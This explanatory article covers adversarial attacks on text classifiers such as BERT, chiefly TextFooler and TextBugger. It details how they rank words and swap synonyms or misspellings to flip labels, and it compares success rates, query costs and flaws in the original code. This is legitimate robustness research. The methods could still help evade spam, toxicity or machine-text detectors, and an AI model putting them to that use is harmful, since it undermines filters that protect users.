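# TextFooler, TextBugger and the transfer of adversarial examples between text classifiers

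## Text classifiers and the ways an attacker can reach them

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of writing a label. Review sites use classifiers to sort comments into positive and negative, forums use them to flag abuse, and mail services use them to catch spam. TextBugger and TextFooler are algorithms that alter a text so that a classifier labels it wrongly, although a human reader would still label it correctly. *TEXTBUGGER* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) introduced TextBugger, which mostly misspells words. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms. TextFooler is still commonly used for comparison. For example, *destroR* (2025), a benchmark for classifiers of Bangla text, lists it as a standard baseline.

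Changing a single word can reverse a classifier's prediction. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which presents a software toolkit containing both attacks, gives the example of a classifier that rates "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. When TextFooler replaces "perfect" with "spotless", the classifier rates the sentence negative with 100% confidence.

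### From words to confidence scores

A classifier first splits the text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. It then looks up each token's vector, usually a list of a few hundred numbers, in a table. For words, this table is called a word embedding, and words that occur in similar contexts tend to have vectors that are close together. The remaining layers of the model combine the vectors into one confidence score per label. In an example from Li and colleagues, the commercial sentiment service ParallelDots returns scores for "positive", "neutral" and "negative" that add up to 1. The predicted label F(x) for a text x is the label y with the highest confidence score F_y(x).

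The experiments repeatedly use three kinds of neural network. A word-based convolutional network (WordCNN) slides filters along the text, each covering a few neighbouring words; Jin and colleagues used filters three, four and five words wide. A word-based long short-term memory network (WordLSTM) processes the words in order and updates a memory at each one. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learns general patterns of language from a large body of unlabelled text before its users train it further on a particular task. Jin and colleagues attacked a version with 12 layers and 110 million parameters.

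A word-based model has a fixed dictionary and represents every string outside it with the same "unknown" vector. An attacker can therefore hide a word from the model by misspelling it. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, illustrate this with the sentence "this film has a special place in my heart". If an attacker changes "heart" to "herat", a reader can still understand the sentence easily, but the model receives the unknown vector instead of the one for "heart". BERT rarely needs an unknown entry because it breaks unfamiliar strings into smaller pieces. A misspelling usually still changes its input, though, because the pieces differ from those of the original word.

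### Adversarial examples, first in images and then in text

The term "adversarial example" comes from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a wrong label of their choosing, such as "ostrich". They found such a change for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and the changes were hard to see. Many of the altered images also misled networks with a different design or different training data, and transfer attacks rely on this effect.

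The method does not carry over directly to text. An attacker can raise a pixel's value by a thousandth, but there is no word a thousandth of the way from "terrible" to "awful". Attacks on images rely on the gradient, which gives the direction in which to move each input number so that the model's error grows fastest. A text classifier's gradients apply to its word vectors, and a slightly shifted vector normally doesn't match any word. The attacker can pick the word with the nearest vector, but Gao and colleagues point out that this word may be unrelated to the original. Li and colleagues found that in some embeddings, even "worst" and "better" are close together.

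Li and colleagues also tested this shortcut on a convolutional network that classified film reviews. They shifted the word vectors along the gradient and took the nearest words. The shortcut succeeded on 36.2% of the reviews, compared with 90.5% for TextBugger, which had the same access to the model.

Changes to text are also harder to hide than changes to images, which can be spread thinly over thousands of pixels. A reader can see every changed word, and one word may reverse the meaning of a sentence. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, observe that two different texts are never truly indistinguishable. An attacker therefore has to find changes that a reader would accept, and has to search for them among discrete options. If each word of a 20-word sentence has ten possible replacements, there are 11^20 versions of the sentence,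 or more than 10^20, which is too many for any attacker to try.

Jin and colleagues define a valid adversarial example x′ of a text x by two conditions:

F(x′) ≠ F(x) and Sim(x′, x) ≥ ε

The model must give the altered text a different label, and the text's similarity to the original, Sim, must be at least ε. Both attacks compute Sim with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate model that turns a sentence into a vector. Sim is the cosine of the angle between the two texts' vectors u and v, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), and equals 1 when the vectors point the same way. Li and colleagues set ε to 0.8.

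The definition assumes that the model labelled x correctly before the change; otherwise a "successful" change might only correct a mistake. The similarity condition is a substitute for the actual requirement that the correct label stay the same, which the attacking program cannot check by itself. Researchers disagree about how well a similarity score can replace that check.

### Early attacks on text

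Gao and colleagues published their attack, DeepWordBug, in January 2018. It estimates which words matter most to the classifier and then misspells them by swapping, replacing, deleting or inserting a letter. Over eight datasets it cut the accuracy of a word-based LSTM by 68% on average. It also cut the accuracy of a character-based convolutional network by 48%, even though that network has no word dictionary from which a misspelled word could be missing.

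Three months later, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues published *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which describes an attack that replaces whole words instead of changing their spelling. It uses a genetic algorithm, a search method based on natural selection, which keeps a population of 60 altered versions of a text. In each round, the algorithm favours the versions that bring the classifier closest to the wrong label, combines them in pairs, and makes another replacement in each offspring. It stops when one version gets the wrong label or after 20 rounds. The attack succeeded on 97% of the film reviews they tried. To check whether people still read the reviews the same way, they asked 20 volunteers to label 100 altered ones, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original label.

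TextBugger combined misspellings with word replacements. TextFooler went back to using only replacements, with a faster search than the genetic one. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, June 2026) presented a new version of the genetic approach.

### Four levels of access

How an attack proceeds depends on what the attacker can learn from the victim model. In *Learning to Attack*, Zang, Hou and colleagues (2020) distinguish four levels of access, in which the attacker can see the model's gradients, its confidence scores, only its labels, or nothing.

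**Gradients.** In the white-box setting, an attacker has the model's parameters and can compute how strongly each word affects the confidence score without sending any trial texts. TextBugger's white-box version ranks words by the derivative of the confidence score with respect to each word. Few outsiders have such access to a commercial service, but Li and colleagues include the setting because it exposes a model's worst-case weaknesses.

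**Confidence scores.** The attacker submits texts and gets the classifier's confidence scores back. Suppose a review scores 0.95 for "positive", and 0.60 once the attacker deletes the word "superb". The label has not changed, but the attacker now knows that "superb" has a large effect on the score. TextFooler, DeepWordBug, the genetic attack and the black-box version of TextBugger all work this way. Li and colleagues describe TextBugger's black-box attacker as receiving "the prediction or confidence scores", but their algorithm subtracts one score from another, so it could not run on labels alone.

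If the service returns only a label, such as "positive", most small changes to a text leave the answer the same, and the attacker learns very little from them. The attack in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) instead starts from an altered text that the classifier already labels wrongly, then moves it back towards the original for as long as the wrong label holds. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) runs three label-only attacks in sequence, drawn from a pool of seven, because each tends to succeed on texts where the others fail. Hiding the scores stops TextFooler and TextBugger in their published form, but not every query attack.

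Some attacks make random spelling changes or paraphrase the text without querying the victim model or using any other feedback. Zang and colleagues call these attacks "blind" and judge most of their success rates unsatisfactory. A transfer attack also needs no trial queries to the victim, but it uses feedback from a surrogate model that the attacker controls.

The term "black-box" is easy to misread because it covers every level of access except the first. In Jin and colleagues' black-box results for TextFooler, the attacker knows nothing about the model's parameters or training data but receives a confidence score for every text submitted.

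### Datasets and measures

Most of the experiments use the same few labelled text datasets. The lengths below come from Jin and colleagues, except the one for toxic comments, which is from Li and colleagues.

| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Single sentences from film reviews | Positive, negative | 20 |
| IMDB | Whole film reviews | Positive, negative | 215 |
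| Yelp | Customer reviews | Positive, negative | 152 |
| AG News | Titles and descriptions of news articles | World, sports, business, science and technology | 43 |
| SNLI | Pairs of sentences | Entailment, neutral, contradiction | 8 |
| Kaggle toxic comments | Comments from Wikipedia | Toxic, non-toxic | 55 |

These lengths are approximate. Li and colleagues give 32 words for MR and Chen and colleagues give 18, probably because each team split and counted tokens differently. For the toxic comments, Li and colleagues merged six categories, such as threats and insults, into one "toxic" label. They also dropped comments of more than 200 words, because some online services limit input length.

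Unlike the rest, SNLI requires the model to judge whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. Alzantot and colleagues allowed their attack to alter only the hypothesis, which left it very few words to change. They attribute the attack's lower success rate on SNLI, 70% compared with 97% on IMDB, to this restriction.

The measures start from the model's original accuracy, the share of unaltered texts that it labels correctly. After-attack accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly once the attacker has applied every successful change. The attack success rate counts only the texts that the model got right at the start:

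success rate = (original accuracy − after-attack accuracy) / original accuracy

Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to attack a WordLSTM on 1,000 IMDB reviews. The model labelled 898 of the original reviews correctly (89.8% accuracy), but only 3 after TextFooler had altered them (0.3%). The attack therefore changed the label of 895 of the 898 reviews, a success rate of 99.7%. Jin and colleagues define the rate more loosely, as wrong predictions divided by adversarial examples, but their published figures fit the formula used here, which divides the number of changed labels by the number of reviews the model first labelled correctly.

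The difference between error rate and attack success rate matters more when the model was less accurate before the attack. On MR, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. BERT then mislabelled 88.5% of the sentences, but it had mislabelled 14.0% without any attack. The success rate counts only the sentences BERT originally labelled correctly, so it is 74.5 / 86.0, or 86.6%.

A success rate means little without the share of words changed, since an attacker who can rewrite half the text will nearly always succeed. TextFooler changed 5.1% of the words in the IMDB example, or about 11 words in a review of average length. Against BERT on MR, it changed 16.7%, or about three words in a sentence of 20. Singh and colleagues show how one measure can improve at the expense of the other. In their best case, their attack cut a model's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE, an older attack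 that takes its replacement words from BERT, cut it to 27.6%. But across their tests, their attack changed almost twice as many words as BAE.

The number of queries measures how much effort an attack takes. TextFooler sent BERT an average of 166 trial texts for each MR sentence and 1,134 for each IMDB review, and Jin and colleagues found that the count grows almost in proportion to the length of the text. Zang and colleagues cite another score-based attack that needed more than 2,000 queries per example. Online services limit free requests per user, so, as Li and colleagues note, attackers in practice have to consider the limit and the cost.

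## Word importance ranking: choosing which words to change

No attacker can try every version of a text, so TextFooler and TextBugger both start by estimating which words the classifier's label depends on most. They then alter those words one at a time, most important first, until the label changes. For a 20-word sentence with ten possible replacements per word, they try at most 200 replacements. The drawback of this approach, called greedy search, is that it never revises an earlier change.

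### Scoring words by deletion

In the black-box setting, both attacks measure a word's importance by deleting it and recording how far the confidence in the correct label falls. Let X be the text, Y its correct label and X∖w the text without the word w. If the classifier still chooses Y after the deletion, TextFooler gives the word the score

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

If the deletion changes the label to another label Z, TextFooler also adds the rise in confidence in Z:

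I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

In an invented example, a two-label classifier rates the review "A tedious film with a single good joke" negative with a confidence of 0.90. The confidence scores below are also invented.

| Deleted word | Confidence in "negative" | Label | Importance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| tedious | 0.40 | Positive | 1.00 |
| single | 0.78 | Negative | 0.12 |
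| film | 0.86 | Negative | 0.04 |
| joke | 0.88 | Negative | 0.02 |
| good | 0.95 | Negative | −0.05 |

Deleting "single" doesn't change the label, so the word's score is the fall in confidence in "negative", 0.90 − 0.78 = 0.12. Deleting "tedious" flips the label to "positive", so its score is the fall in confidence in "negative" (from 0.90 to 0.40) plus the rise in confidence in "positive" (from 0.10 to 0.60), or 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00. "Good" gets a negative score because deleting it raises confidence in "negative". The review without "tedious" is not an adversarial example, since the deletion changes its meaning. TextFooler uses deletions only to rank the words, and would next look for a synonym of "tedious".

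With two labels, the extra term doesn't change the order. The two confidence scores add up to 1, so the term doubles the score of any word whose deletion flips the label, and those words already cause the largest drops in the correct label's confidence. With three or more labels, the term can change the order. Suppose the correct label starts at 0.80. Deleting one word lowers it to 0.40 but leaves it in first place, so that word scores 0.40. Deleting a second word instead lowers it only to 0.45 but raises another label from 0.15 to 0.50, so the second word scores 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70 and ranks higher.

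TextFooler removes stop words, such as "the" and "when", from the list because replacing them tends to break the grammar. It does this after scoring them, so it has already used a query on each. Li and colleagues kept stop words in TextBugger because they found that these words also affect predictions.

### TextBugger's two rankings

The black-box version of TextBugger selects sentences before it scores any words. Li and colleagues reason that most sentences in a review describe facts and only a few carry the opinion. TextBugger submits each sentence to the classifier on its own, discards those that get a different label from the whole document, and sorts the rest by the classifier's confidence. It then takes the top sentence, scores each word by how much confidence falls when that word is deleted, and starts altering the words. The score does not include TextFooler's extra term.

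In the negative review "I watched this on a long flight. The acting is dreadful. The music is lovely.", the classifier might give the three sentences confidence scores for "negative" of 0.55, 0.97 and 0.05. TextBugger would drop the sentence about the music and begin with the acting. It would need three queries for the sentences and four for the words before making its first change, whereas TextFooler would delete all 15 words in turn. If misspelling "dreadful" is enough to change the classifier's label, TextBugger never scores the words about the flight. Scoring sentences separately can go wrong when a sentence depends on its context. "I expected a masterpiece" looks positive alone, even in a review where it is part of the complaint.

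The white-box version needs no deletions. It scores the word x_i by the derivative of the confidence in the predicted label y:

C(x_i) = ∂F_y(x) / ∂x_i

A single backward calculation through the network yields this derivative for every word. Because the model represents each word as a vector, the derivative is a vector too. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) scored each word by the length of a similar vector, the gradient of the model's error.

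Ranking words by gradient has no clear advantage over ranking them by deletion. In 12 of the 15 comparisons that Yoo and colleagues ran, deleting words or masking them with an "unknown" token worked as well as the gradient or better. This may be because a gradient describes the effect of a very small shift in a word's vector, while an attack replaces the whole word, which is a much larger change. However, *WADBERT* (2026), which presents a detector for attacks on websites, reports that an attack with gradient-based ranking beat TextFooler and three other black-box attacks on both datasets. The attacks in that test also drew their replacement words from different sources, so the ranking may not explain the lead.

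*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) tested how well different rankings find the words that an attack has already altered. Ranking by gradient placed those words nearest the top. This is useful to a defender, but it doesn't show that ranking by gradient is the best way to choose which words to alter.

### How much the order matters

Jin and colleagues tested the ranking step by attacking BERT without it. TextFooler changed the same share of words as before, but chose them at random.

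| Dataset | Words changed | Accuracy before attack | After attack, random words | After attack, ranked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 16.7% | 86.0% | 68.3% | 11.5% |
| AG News | 22.0% | 94.2% | 80.8% | 12.5% |
| SNLI | 18.5% | 89.4% | 59.2% | 4.0% |

On MR, the attack success rate fell from 86.6% to 20.6%. Li and colleagues altered a random 10% of the words in each sentence and succeeded on only 0.5% to 2.7% of texts across three datasets and three models. TextBugger succeeded on at least 80% of texts while altering a similar share of words.

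Both experiments limit how many words the attacker may change, which makes random choice look worse. Yoo and colleagues instead let the attack go through the words in random order until the label changed or no words were left. With replacements from HowNet, a database of word meanings, random order succeeded against BERT on 48.8% of MR texts and deletion ranking on 53.6%. The gap was larger on the longer Yelp reviews, where random order succeeded on 72.3% and deletion ranking on 91.9%.

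Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, found a similar pattern on IMDB. Changing words in random order succeeded on 90.5% of reviews and altered 13.3% of the words, while their own ranking succeeded on 96.4% and altered 7.5%. So an attacker with no limit on changes can often succeed without a ranking, but will alter more of the text.

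When the rules for replacements are very strict, the order in which words are changed hardly matters. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, attacked BERT on MR and allowed only replacements whose word vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the original. Random order succeeded on 16.8% of texts and deletion ranking on 17.0%. Under that rule the average word has only 0.72 possible replacements, even before the other constraints apply, so there are few options to search.

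Berger and colleagues also tried a method that goes through the words in random order and always picks the most distant permitted replacement. It reached 12.3% with about five queries per text. With no constraints, it reached 78.3% with about 11 queries, while deletion ranking reached 99.8% with about 148. They concluded that benchmarks with such tight constraints and such easily fooled victim models cannot show which search method is better.

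### Where deletion scores mislead

Deletion tests each word separately, so it can miss an important word when another word in the text has a similar effect. Suppose a classifier rates "A dull and tedious film" negative with a confidence of 0.95. Deleting "dull" lowers the confidence to 0.94, and deleting "tedious" lowers it to 0.93, because the other word is still there. Deleting both lowers it to 0.35. The two words that decide the label score only 0.01 and 0.02, and might rank below "film". TextFooler can still succeed, since it works down the whole list and keeps any replacement that lowers the confidence, but it may change several unimportant words before it reaches "dull" and "tedious".

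Deletion can also leave incomplete sentences, such as "The acting is", and a classifier's confidence might fall because of the odd wording rather than the missing word. Maheshwary and colleagues raise this objection and add that deletion changes the meaning of the text the attacker is trying to measure. Masking keeps the word's position but inserts an equally unnatural token. In Yoo and colleagues' tests, deletion and masking performed about equally.

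Removing a word may also affect the classifier differently from replacing it. The word that ranks highest can have no acceptable synonym, or only synonyms that the classifier treats in the same way. PWWS, a ranking method from 2019, accounts for this by scoring each word as the fall in confidence when it is masked, multiplied by the largest fall that any of its replacements causes. Against BERT on MR with HowNet replacements, PWWS raised the success rate from 53.6% to 73.6%, but needed 205 queries per successful attack instead of 59.

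The ranking can also go out of date. Once the attacker has replaced "dull", "tedious" becomes far more important, but TextFooler doesn't recalculate its scores. A full greedy search avoids this by trying every replacement for every remaining word after each change. It succeeded on 78.6% of the same MR texts, 25 points more than deletion ranking. Most of that gain probably comes from testing actual replacements, because PWWS also tests them and comes within five points of the full search while keeping a fixed order. On Yelp, PWWS did slightly better than the full search, so an outdated ranking seems to be a fairly small problem.

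Another remedy is to undo some of the replacements afterwards. *SEP-Attack* (2026) describes a transfer attack that replaces words in a fixed order until the text differs too much from the original. The attack then tests the effect of putting each original word back, and restores the ones that matter least.

### Ranking compared with other searches

Yoo and colleagues compared search methods with the same permitted replacements and constraints. Beam search works like the full greedy search but keeps several of the best altered texts at each step (eight here). Alzantot and colleagues introduced the genetic search. Particle swarm optimization, which Zang and colleagues adapted to text, also keeps a population of altered texts and moves each towards the best versions found so far. The results below are for BERT with HowNet replacements, and the query counts are averages per successful attack.

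| Search method | MR success | MR queries | Yelp success | Yelp queries | Yelp words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 48.8% | 49 | 72.3% | 279 | 7.5% |
| Gradient ranking | 56.6% | 46 | 77.6% | 189 | 5.6% |
| Deletion ranking | 53.6% | 59 | 91.9% | 364 | 5.1% |
| PWWS ranking | 73.6% | 205 | 95.1% | 1,300 | 3.1% |
| Full greedy search | 78.6% | 214 | 93.2% | 3,668 | 2.5% |
| Beam search | 81.2% | 632 | 95.6% | 19,810 | 2.4% |
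| Genetic search | 80.0% | 1,670 | 89.3% | 11,015 | 4.2% |
| Particle swarm | 82.4% | 2,039 | 96.6% | 62,346 | 6.1% |

On Yelp, beam search gains less than four points over deletion ranking and uses 54 times as many queries. Text length explains much of the difference in queries. With a ranking, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of words (W × T). A full greedy search starts again after every change, so its queries can grow with the square of the length (W² × T), and beam search multiplies that by the number of texts it keeps. Yoo and colleagues therefore recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and ranking for anything longer than a few sentences.

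Morris and colleagues compared TextFooler's search with the genetic search, using BERT and 1,000 MR texts. Under TextFooler's constraints, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of texts and TextFooler's search on 91.1%, but the genetic search needed 3,226 queries per text, while TextFooler's needed 77. Under stricter constraints, the success rates were 12.0% and 10.6%, and the genetic search used more than 160 times as many queries. TextFooler's search is therefore slightly weaker, and its higher published success rate came from looser constraints. An attacker with a limited number of queries would still have good reason to prefer TextFooler's search.

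### Cheaper rankings

Deletion ranking takes one query per word. For an average IMDB review, that is about a fifth of the queries TextFooler sends to BERT, and most of the rest test synonyms. When constraints rule out most synonyms, ranking uses more queries than testing synonyms does. In Yoo and colleagues' strictest setting on MR, deletion ranking used 29 queries per successful attack, compared with 12 for random order.

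An attacker can save queries by deleting many words at once instead of one at a time. *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (Ghosh and Rusert, 2024) describes a method that deletes each half of the text in turn and keeps the half whose deletion lowers the classifier's confidence more. It repeats this on that half until one word is left. This takes about 2 × log₂(n) queries for a text of n words, or roughly 16 for a 215-word review. In the paper's test on 1,000 IMDB reviews, the method took 17.2 queries on average to find the first word to change, compared with 230.6 for deleting each word in turn.

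In 583 of the 1,000 reviews, though, the word that deletion ranked highest was not among the first ten that halving found. Some of the words that halving found instead may be useful, because removing half a text can expose a pair like "dull" and "tedious" that single deletions miss. Even so, when Ghosh and Rusert tried halving in a full attack on Yelp, the attack used 32% fewer queries but was five points less effective. Halving also takes more queries than deletion if the attacker has to change most of the words.

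Maheshwary and colleagues rank words partly with a separate model trained on different data from the victim's, such as Yelp reviews when the victim was trained on IMDB. Without querying the victim, this model gives each word an attention weight, which measures how much the model relies on that word. They then group each word's possible replacements by similarity, submit one from each group to the victim, and multiply the largest fall in confidence by the attention weight. Against BERT on IMDB, this cut TextFooler's queries from 1,130 to 750 and lowered its success rate from 98.8% to 98.4%.

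*Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) describes an attack on detectors of machine-generated text that needs about 63 queries per success, roughly a quarter as many as rivals including TextFooler. The attack can also get its feedback from a surrogate model, without sending the victim any trial texts. *TF-Attack* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses ChatGPT to sort the words of a text into five levels of importance, which takes one request however long the text is. The attack can then replace all the words on one level together.

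Li, Chen and colleagues chose to rank words independently of the victim model, partly because the important words differ between models. When they scored the same sentence on two victim models, a few words stood out for BERT, while the scores for LLaMA, a large language model, were almost equal. A ranking based on nearly equal scores gives the attacker little guidance about which words to change.

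Deletion ranking also depends on confidence scores. *LBA* (2026) presents an attack for victim models that return only a label, designed for attackers who can make few queries. With its best settings, the attack changed 12.4% of the words in MR texts to fool BERT. In one example, it fooled a LLaMA model by replacing "notch" with "buttocks" and "prompt" with "expeditious".

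## TextFooler: replacing important words with synonyms

TextFooler ranks the words of a text by importance, then takes each in turn and searches for a synonym that lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label.

### How TextFooler chooses a replacement

For each word on the list, the algorithm that Jin and colleagues published goes through five steps:

1. It finds the 50 words whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity with the word's own vector, and drops any with a similarity of 0.7 or less.
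2. It drops candidates that are a different part of speech, such as a noun offered in place of a verb.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and drops those that change the Universal Sentence Encoder's vector for the text too much.
4. It submits the surviving versions of the text to the victim model.
5. If any version gets a wrong label, the attack ends with whichever of these is closest in meaning to the original. If none does, TextFooler keeps the version with the lowest confidence in the correct label and moves on to the next word.

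In the last case, TextFooler replaces the word only if doing so lowers the confidence further than earlier changes already have.

The word vectors in step 1 are "counter-fitted", meaning their makers adjusted an existing embedding to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Allowing more than 50 candidates, or a similarity below 0.7, would give the attack more words to try but also more poor synonyms.

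Even counter-fitted vectors produce some strange candidates, and the sentence check in step 3 removes many of them. When Jin and colleagues switched the check off, TextFooler replaced "expressive" in "their computer animated faces are very expressive" with "diction" instead of "affective". The attack also became stronger, cutting BERT's accuracy on MR to 6.2% instead of 11.5%. The check made little difference on SNLI, where accuracy was 3.6% without it and 4.0% with it. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the encoder, which is less sensitive to changes of meaning in very short texts.

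TextFooler skips a list of stop words, which TextAttack reproduces from the released program. The list includes "no", "not", "never" and "nothing", so the attack cannot reverse a sentence's meaning by altering one of these negations. It also includes a few words that can express an opinion, such as "empty", so TextFooler cannot replace that word in a review that calls a film "empty".

### A film review, step by step

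Jin and colleagues give an example from their attack on a WordLSTM trained on MR. The original review is negative: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." In the altered version, the characters are in "impossibly engineered circumstances" and "fully estranged from reality", and the classifier labels the review positive.

The paper shows only the first and last versions. The order of the changes and the confidence scores below are invented.

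| Change | Confidence in "negative" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | Negative |
| "contrived" to "engineered" | 0.76 | Negative |
| "totally" to "fully" | 0.62 | Negative |
| "situations" to "circumstances" | 0.44 | Positive |

Suppose "contrived" ranks first and its neighbours include "engineered", "fabricated" and "ploy". The part-of-speech filter removes "ploy" because it is a noun. The classifier still labels the review negative with either remaining word, but its confidence falls to 0.81 with "fabricated" and 0.76 with "engineered", so TextFooler keeps "engineered". It handles "totally" in the same way.

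Suppose that replacing "situations" with either "circumstances" or "cases" changes the label. TextFooler now chooses by meaning instead of confidence and takes "circumstances", even if "cases" would have lowered the classifier's confidence in the original label further. The attack then stops without trying any word further down the list.

TextFooler changed three of the 12 words here, or 25%, compared with an average of 14.9% for this model and dataset. The replacements also soften the criticism slightly, since "engineered" is milder than "contrived". But a reader would still take the review as negative because it describes the characters as "estranged from reality".

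Another example in the same table appears to have its original and adversarial versions swapped. The text labelled as the original has "face your scares", while the text labelled as TextFooler's output has "face your fears", which a reviewer would be more likely to write. Jin and colleagues quote "the big metaphorical wave" from the labelled output as evidence that TextFooler produces fluent text, but the reviewer probably wrote that phrase.

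### Results from 2019

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset. They used the datasets already described and a collection of news articles that a classifier has to label real or fake. These articles average 885 words. The arrows show accuracy before and after the attack.

| Dataset | WordCNN | WordLSTM | BERT | Words changed (BERT) | Queries (BERT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 78.0% → 2.8% | 80.7% → 3.1% | 86.0% → 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
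| IMDB | 89.2% → 0.0% | 89.8% → 0.3% | 90.9% → 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 93.8% → 1.1% | 96.0% → 2.1% | 97.0% → 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG News | 91.5% → 1.5% | 91.3% → 3.8% | 94.2% → 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news | 96.7% → 15.9% | 94.0% → 16.4% | 97.8% → 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

On all five datasets, BERT kept the most accuracy, and TextFooler had to change more words and send more queries to fool it. Jin and colleagues conclude that more accurate models are generally harder to attack. On SNLI, however, BERT kept only 4.0% accuracy, while ESIM, an older and less accurate model for comparing sentences, kept 5.1%. Against BERT, TextFooler changed only one or two of the eight words in an average hypothesis and needed 60 queries.

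All three models were most robust on the fake-news data, but the average for that data combines two very different tasks. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a classifier label a real article fake and much harder to make it label a fake article real. They consider this intuitive but don't explain it. One possible reason is that odd synonyms make a professional article look less professional, while a fake article may contain too many signs of being fake for a few synonyms to hide. Someone spreading fake news would need fake articles to be labeled real, so the overall figures probably overstate how useful TextFooler would be to them.

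The paper also gives the average similarity between original and altered texts, which was 0.86 for BERT on IMDB and 0.65 on MR. Across the classification results, the share of words changed accounts for 94% of the variation in average similarity. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that both measures are useful, but it also means that the similarity scores add little to the figures for words changed.

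TextFooler was less effective when Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) ran it as a baseline for their own attack in *BAE*. It cut BERT's accuracy from 85.3% to 30.7% on MR and from 85% to 32% on IMDB. Garg and Ramakrishnan trained their own victim models and mention a minimum sentence similarity of 0.8, so stricter settings may explain much of the difference.

### The comparison with TextBugger

Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler with three earlier attacks. On IMDB, they report that TextFooler had a success rate of 99.7% and changed 5.1% of words, while TextBugger had a success rate of 86.7% and changed 6.9%. They say the attacks had the same target model and dataset. However, the TextBugger figures are identical to those Li and colleagues had published for an LSTM they trained themselves, so Jin and colleagues seem to have copied them instead of running TextBugger on their own model.

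The two LSTMs differed slightly. Li and colleagues attacked one that used 300-dimensional word vectors and was 90.7% accurate. Jin and colleagues' model used 200-dimensional vectors and was 89.8% accurate on the texts they attacked.

The attacks also had different access to the target model, since the 86.7% comes from TextBugger's white-box version and TextFooler had only confidence scores. If this mattered, it should have helped TextBugger. The similarity rules favoured TextFooler. TextBugger compares every new version with the original text and gives up once the similarity falls to 0.8. TextFooler's published algorithm compares each new version only with the previous one.

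The gap of 13 points therefore doesn't show that synonyms work better than misspellings. A fair test would run both attacks on the same victim model, with the same texts and similarity rules. The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues also worked under tighter constraints than TextFooler. Morris and colleagues put the minimum word similarity at 0.75 for the genetic attack and 0.5 for TextFooler.

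### Differences between the paper and the program

That 0.5 is surprising because the TextFooler paper gives the minimum word similarity as 0.7. The notes to TextAttack's version of TextFooler also give 0.5, citing an analysis of the released code and some test results. The two sources for 0.5 are not independent, because Morris and several colleagues also created TextAttack.

The limit on word similarity strongly affects the success rate. When Morris and colleagues removed this limit from their stricter version of TextFooler, its success rate against BERT on MR rose from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the limit on sentence similarity instead raised it to 28.7%.

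The sentence check contains what TextAttack's notes describe as a mistake. The program measures the angle θ between the vectors of two texts and should convert it into a similarity score from 0 to 1 with the formula

similarity = 1 − θ/π

According to the notes, Jin and colleagues' code leaves out the division by π and requires 1 − θ to be at least 0.5, so it accepts only angles up to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. With the correct formula, the same threshold would have accepted angles up to 90 degrees, and hardly any single replacement would have failed the check. To reproduce the code's behaviour, TextAttack uses the correct formula with a threshold of 1 − 0.5/π, or about 0.841, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.88.

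The mistake also makes the published similarity scores harder to interpret. The paper describes them as cosines. If they are, the average of 0.65 on MR is far below 0.88. If they are on the program's own scale, 0.65 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.94, and the altered texts are much closer to the originals than a cosine of 0.65 would suggest.

The paper is inconsistent about which texts the check compares. In the prose, TextFooler compares each candidate version with the source text, but in the pseudocode it compares the candidate with the current version, which may already contain several replacements. TextAttack follows the pseudocode. Comparing with the current version lets small shifts add up, so three replacements that each turn the vector by just under 29 degrees could together turn it by almost 86.

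In TextAttack's version, the check covers only a window of 15 words around the change. This makes it stricter on long texts, because one new word would barely affect the vector of a whole 215-word review. The check does not apply to texts shorter than 15 words. If the original program has a similar exemption, that would help explain why removing the check had so little effect on SNLI, where the average hypothesis has eight words.

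TextAttack also lets nouns replace verbs and verbs replace nouns, although the paper requires the same part of speech.

A GitHub user noticed that the program also differs from the paper in the ranking step. The paper describes deleting each word, but the program replaces it with a placeholder for an unknown word. Someone who had tried both methods replied that the results were not obviously different.

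### Three kinds of error

Jin and colleagues describe three ways in which TextFooler's replacements go wrong, though they don't count how often each occurs.

Some replacements match the wrong sense of a word. TextFooler changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Show" can mean "prove", which testimony can do, but here the man is holding out money. An embedding gives each word the same vector in every sentence, so the neighbours of "show" include words for all of its senses. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks*, found a stranger case, in which "a portrait of grace" became "a spitting of grace", possibly because of the phrase "spitting image".

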